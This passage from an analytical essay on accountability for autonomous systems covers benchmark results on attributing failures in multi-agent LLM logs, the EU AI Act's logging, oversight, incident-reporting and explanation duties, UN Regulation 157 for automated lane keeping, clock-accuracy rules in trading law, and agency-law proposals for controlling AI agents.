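Tests with known answers avoid part of this selection problem. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked together. People marked which agent was responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then asked language models to identify the agent and the step from the logs.

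The best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Giving a model the whole log tended to work better for finding the agent, while going through the log step by step worked better for finding the step where the error occurred. An investigator could use such a tool to decide what to read first, but could not fairly blame a supplier based on its answer.

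Accurate time stamps are necessary for some disputes, but they do not by themselves reveal the cause. Every log in the test listed its events in order, yet the models still scored low on identifying the step that mattered. METR's researchers had a similar problem on a much larger scale when they used AI agents to search over a thousand long transcripts.

The idea of a single decisive error also fits real accidents poorly. In Tempe, either an attentive operator or software that remembered the woman's earlier positions could probably have prevented the crash. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions. Uber had decided to put only one person in the car months before the car's log began, so treating the earliest mistake in the log as decisive would miss that decision. The NTSB learned about it from company records and interviews,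 and no analysis of the car's data could have revealed it.

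## Laws and standards: what must be recorded, explained and reported, and by when

Laws and technical standards increasingly determine which records are available to investigators. Some also set deadlines, in units from days to millionths of a second. They are good evidence of what lawmakers and engineers demand before a machine is used, while it runs and after something goes wrong. But they do not show whether companies comply, or whether compliance makes anyone accountable.

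### Which machines the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its duties apply only to *high-risk* systems and fall on either the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, or the *deployer*, which uses it professionally. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Annex III lists the purposes, such as credit scoring, hiring and the management of road traffic. Annex I lists the product laws. Section A covers laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and Section B covers laws on cars, trains and aircraft, including drones.

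The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that very little of it applies directly to products in Section B, mainly the provisions on classification, testing and changes to other laws. The Act's rules on logs, oversight and explanations therefore do not apply directly to the self-driving car or the rescue drones. The laws for each sector are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course".

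The amendments also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which affects robots like those in the factory cell. The European Commission must now add matching requirements on logs, human oversight and incident reports to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions it must copy does not include the right to an explanation.

That leaves systems such as a bank's lending program, a traffic controller at a city junction, and a home rehabilitation system that counts as a medical device and needs an outside safety assessment. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, which include the lending program and the traffic controller, and a year later for Annex I systems, which include the rehabilitation system. The amendments postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and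 national authorities were not ready.

The postponement applies to Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26, which cover logs, information, oversight and the duties of deployers, but does not change their wording. Article 73 on incident reports and Article 86 on explanations are in another chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But both concern only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, so the two articles will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

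A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A rehabilitation system first sold in July 2028 could still be on sale years later without the logs required of newer models. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

| When | Duty | Article | Time limit |
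|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Tell the deployer how to interpret the output | 13 | Before the system goes on sale |
| Before use | Design the system so that people can oversee it | 14 | Before the system goes on sale |
| During operation | Log events automatically | 12 | No clock accuracy set |
| During operation | Let a person override or stop the system | 14 | None stated |
| After an event | Keep the logs | 19 and 26 | At least six months |
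| After an event | Report a serious incident | 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| After an event | Explain an individual decision | 86 | None stated |

### Before and during operation

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer to interpret the output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, human oversight, and how to collect and read its logs. The manual for a traffic-light controller, for example, might warn that its cameras often miss cyclists in heavy rain. An operator can study the manual at her own pace, but she can't use it to find out why the lights changed a moment ago.

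According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, which gives the current legal text, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

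Article 12 does not require other systems to log the time of each event, and it sets no standard of clock accuracy for them. A junction controller whose clock was a minute slow would not break an explicit rule, but it might fail the general requirement that traceability be "appropriate to the intended purpose", because a one-minute error is large for events at a junction. Technical standards may eventually specify how accurate clocks must be.

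The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

None of these articles sets a deadline for an explanation while the system runs. Article 14 arguably implies one, because a person can only prevent an action that has not happened yet. If a junction controller plans to close a lane in five minutes and the operator needs the reason to decide whether to allow it, she must receive it within those five minutes. The argument is much weaker for an emergency stop, because nobody could review it in time. The proportionality wording probably allows the designer to rely on testing and fixed safety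 limits instead.

The same article contains a clearer rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This avoids the timing problem by delaying action until people have checked the match. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate. The rule would not work for a car in an emergency, because waiting would be dangerous.

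### After an event

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control, as datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* explains. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. A rejected borrower who first asks questions in the eighth month might therefore find the logs gone, although a lender that expects complaints that late should arguably keep them longer.

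If a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A *serious incident* is one that leads to any of the following, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights;
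- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the provider's own deadlines. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This limit falls to 10 days for a death, and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of the law that spreads across several member states. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

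The delay in the Medicare case illustrates how strict these limits are, although the Act did not govern that intrusion into an Australian website. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August and sent its email on 10 September. A 15-day limit would have expired by 27 August, at least two weeks before the email. But because the limit starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, it would not have covered the previous eight weeks or so, when OpenAI may not have known about the intrusion.

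Article 73 also lets a provider warn the authorities quickly with an incomplete report and send a full one later. The provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An engineer who wants to repair a junction controller at once must therefore tell them first, which gives them a chance to secure a copy of the faulty version.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation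 under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

Article 86 gives the rejected loan applicant a right to an explanation, but not the passenger in the ravine, because it does not cover the products in Annex I. It also excludes the infrastructure systems in Annex III, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists road traffic among them, so a driver stuck at a junction cannot use it against the traffic controller. The right therefore applies mainly to people affected by decisions on paper, who can usually wait for an explanation.

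Even for them, Article 86 sets no deadline. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Its effect is likely to be limited beside the older right in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, according to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society. A company normally has one month to answer a request under the GDPR, and can extend this by two months for complex cases.

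One provision of the 2026 amendments comes closer to Bovens's definition of accountability because it makes the EU's AI Office a forum that can question some companies and penalise them for not answering. The office can order these companies to explain their systems, keep their data and answer requests for information within a period it sets, measured in days or weeks. Its powers cover systems such as an agent that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not products under Annex I. If a company fails to comply with certain orders, the office can impose payments for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. A company with worldwide sales of 3.65 billion euros a year, or 10 million a day, could owe 500,000 euros a day.

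It is too early to know how well these laws and standards work, but critics already see problems in the wording. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, expresses doubt that authorities can apply the threshold for serious incidents uniformly. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It missed that date and issued a draft on 26 September, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

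*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs, which record inputs, outputs, times and errors, are insufficient when people and AI systems work together. Many failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do what, or from a supervisor who did not really supervise. A junction controller's log might show that the operator clicked "approve" at 8.02, but not that she believed a colleague had already checked the plan.

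### A scale for transparency and a recorder for robots

The AI Act's transparency requirements are broad, and engineers need requirements they can test. IEEE 7001-2021, the final version of the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues described, defines separate levels of transparency for each of five audiences. A robot can therefore reach a high level for users and a low one for accident investigators. Designers can use the levels to specify how transparent a new robot should be, and assessors can use them to test an existing one.

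The draft's transparency levels for users run from 0 (none) to 5. At level 1 the user gets a manual, and at level 2 she gets interactive training to practice using the robot. Level 3 is the button that gives a brief, immediate explanation of what the robot has just done. At level 4 she can also ask what the robot would do in a hypothetical situation. At level 5 the robot explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to her needs.

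Levels 1, 2 and 4 help the user before an action and level 3 helps her just after one, so the higher levels do more than deliver the same explanation faster. A driver who must supervise a car in an emergency may find rehearsal and hypothetical questions more useful than the button, because she can take her time over them. The draft also does not define "immediate" in seconds, so the delivery robot that took about 20 seconds to produce an explanation might pass or fail level 3, depending on the assessor.

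In an earlier paper, *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and his colleague Marina Jirotka argue that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder for investigators to use. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. US rules require a modern airliner's recorder to store at least 88 kinds of measurement and keep the last 25 hours, so the technology required is modest, though a camera produces far more data than an altimeter.

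The two researchers think the box is essential for finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore for establishing accountability. They also expect the public not to trust robots without it. Their argument supports the weak reading of the claim about timing, because they ask only for timely records, and records of the robot's internal states would preserve some of its reasons as well as its movements.

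### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation 157 sets much more exact times for cars. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without the driver's input. Countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules, including EU members and Japan but not the United States, have been able to approve such cars since January 2021. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

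When the system reaches its limits, it must issue a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over. It must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which normally means slowing to a stop. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe failure of the car or the system.

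If the system knows in advance where it will have to stop driving, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop the car before that point without her help. If the car holds a speed of 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, it covers 361 metres in the ten seconds before it brakes. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for the manoeuvre, takes another 36.1²/8, or 163 metres, so the request has to come about 524 metres before the end of the permitted stretch.

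Ten seconds is about twice the 5.2 seconds estimated earlier for a driver to hear, understand and act on six spoken words. That would leave time for a short reason, but the regulation does not require one. The display must show hands on a steering wheel, and explanatory text is optional. The lawmakers evidently thought it more urgent to tell a driver that she must take over than to explain why.

The regulation gives the driver no time to respond in an emergency. It treats a collision as imminent if the car would have to brake at 5 metres per second squared or more to avoid it. A car travelling at 25 metres per second that has to stop for a deer within 50 metres must brake at 25²/(2 × 50), or at least 6.25 metres per second squared, so on a suitable motorway the system would have to react without human approval.

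The car must also have a recorder, which the regulation calls a *data storage system for automated driving*. It records when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry contains the date, the time to the second and, where appropriate, the reason. If the system asked the driver to take over because she unbuckled her seat belt, the recorder must store that reason even if the display never showed it to her.

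The recorded time may be wrong by up to one second in either direction. This is less precise than the Tempe timeline, which separated events less than 0.2 seconds apart. But if several entries share a time stamp, the recorder must still show their order, so an investigator could establish whether the driver took over before or after an emergency manoeuvre began, even if both happened within the same second.

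The entries the regulation requires show very well whether the person or the system was in control, but they are less useful for explaining why the software drove as it did. They do not include camera images or the software's classification of objects, so the investigators in Tempe could not have discovered from these entries alone that the software kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions. Answering other questions of accountability depends on what else the manufacturer has stored.

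### When clocks disagree

The one-second tolerance becomes a problem when an accident involves two cars. If each clock can be wrong by up to E, one may be fast by E and the other slow by E, so the recorded gap between an event in one car and an event in the other can differ from the true gap by as much as 2E. The order of the events is certain only if their recorded times are more than 2E apart.

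With E = 1 second, suppose car A records an emergency manoeuvre at 10:00:04 and car B records one at 10:00:05. If A's clock is 0.9 seconds slow and B's is 0.9 seconds fast, A actually braked at 10:00:04.9 and B at 10:00:04.1. B braked first, but the records show A braking first, so an insurer using them to decide which driver started the chain of events would blame the wrong one. Recording the times to more decimal places would not help, because the clocks would still be wrong.

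Investigators can sometimes work out the order of events without accurate clocks. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport pointed out that a message must be sent before it can arrive. If car A broadcasts a numbered warning and car B's log contains that number, A sent the warning before B received it, whatever the clocks show. This works only for events connected by messages, so the logs of cars that never communicated contain no such evidence.

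Financial regulators faced this problem early, because trading programs at different firms react to the same prices within a fraction of a millisecond. To detect manipulation, an authority may need to know whether a firm bought shares before or after a competitor's order arrived. In 2017 the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/574 set the smallest unit that the time stamps of trading venues and their members had to show, and limited how far their clocks could differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time. A 2025 regulation replaced it and extended the duty to more kinds of firm.

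The table compares the limits of 2017 with the rule for cars. The last column is 2E, before any rounding of the time stamps.

| Activity | Largest clock error | Unit recorded | Gap needed to be sure of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 200 microseconds |
| Most other automated trading | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds |
| Trading by voice | 1 second | 1 second | 2 seconds |
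| Automated lane keeping | 1 second | 1 second | 2 seconds |

Trading venues also had to meet the 100-microsecond limit if their systems processed an order in a millisecond or less, while slower venues had a limit of one millisecond. The limits depend on the speed of the activity, and telephone trading can have a looser one because traders rarely take two important actions within the same second. By this logic, the limit for car recorders looks far too loose. It is no stricter than the limit for telephone trading, although a car at 130 km/h travels 72 metres in two seconds. Manufacturers could record time much more accurately at little cost, because satellite navigation receivers also supply accurate time.

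Trading law also sets a deadline that applies while the algorithm is running. Under Regulation 2017/589, another EU regulation from the same package, a firm that trades by algorithm must monitor its orders in real time, and its system must alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event. The alert need not explain why the algorithm behaved oddly. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately in an emergency. The five-second rule shows that lawmakers can set a time limit in seconds for alerting people, but the AI Act contains no comparable time limit.

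Financial markets are a favourable case because every order passes through a venue that keeps its own records, the authorities have long experience, and firms can afford accurate clocks. But if a program sold 50 microseconds after a large order appeared, an investigator would still have to find out whether the program was reacting to that order.

### Explaining before and after: the argument from agency law

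Software agents that shop, book and post on a user's behalf raise the old legal question of how someone can control a representative who knows more than she does. Agency law addresses this question for people, covering relationships in which one person, the *principal*, agrees that another, the *agent*, may act for her in dealings with others, subject to her control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, requires human agents to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want to know, which helps her decide what should happen next. They must also keep accounts of the money and property they handle for her, so she can check what has already happened.

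Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for technical ways to avoid them. They argue against simply treating software as a human agent, because incentives and penalties work on people, whereas engineers can limit a program directly. For example, the interface through which an agent deals with a shop or airline can refuse requests the agent has no authority to make. Developers could also train agents to put the user's interests first, imitating a human agent's duty of loyalty.

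The proposal also draws on explainable AI research to help users deal with an agent's mistakes afterwards, and adds an option for explaining before the agent acts. These explanations are meant to help users correct or prevent the agent's actions, including by understanding when and how to reverse them.

One of their examples is a request to plan *and book* a two-week trip to Bora Bora. Before paying, an agent could explain that it has chosen a cheaper, non-refundable fare and wait an hour for the user's answer. If it explains only afterwards, the user finds out too late to choose a refundable fare. For a booking she can cancel free of charge, the later explanation may be just as good, although asking first usually causes only a short delay.

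In another example, a business lets an agent handle its sales, and the agent sells a product for half its value. If it makes a thousand sales an hour, the owner cannot review the reason for each one. She could require the agent to explain any price below a set limit and wait for her approval, and to log the rest for later review. Desai and Riedl warn that an agent's speed may let it make mistakes at a greater rate and cost than a person would.

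This argument is about what software agents should do, and it describes no law that requires them to explain themselves at either time. It also rests on the principal's need to control the agent, which is different from a third party's need to hold someone responsible. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, whose customer-service software promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer. The airline was liable for the promise, even though nobody there had received an explanation before the software made it.
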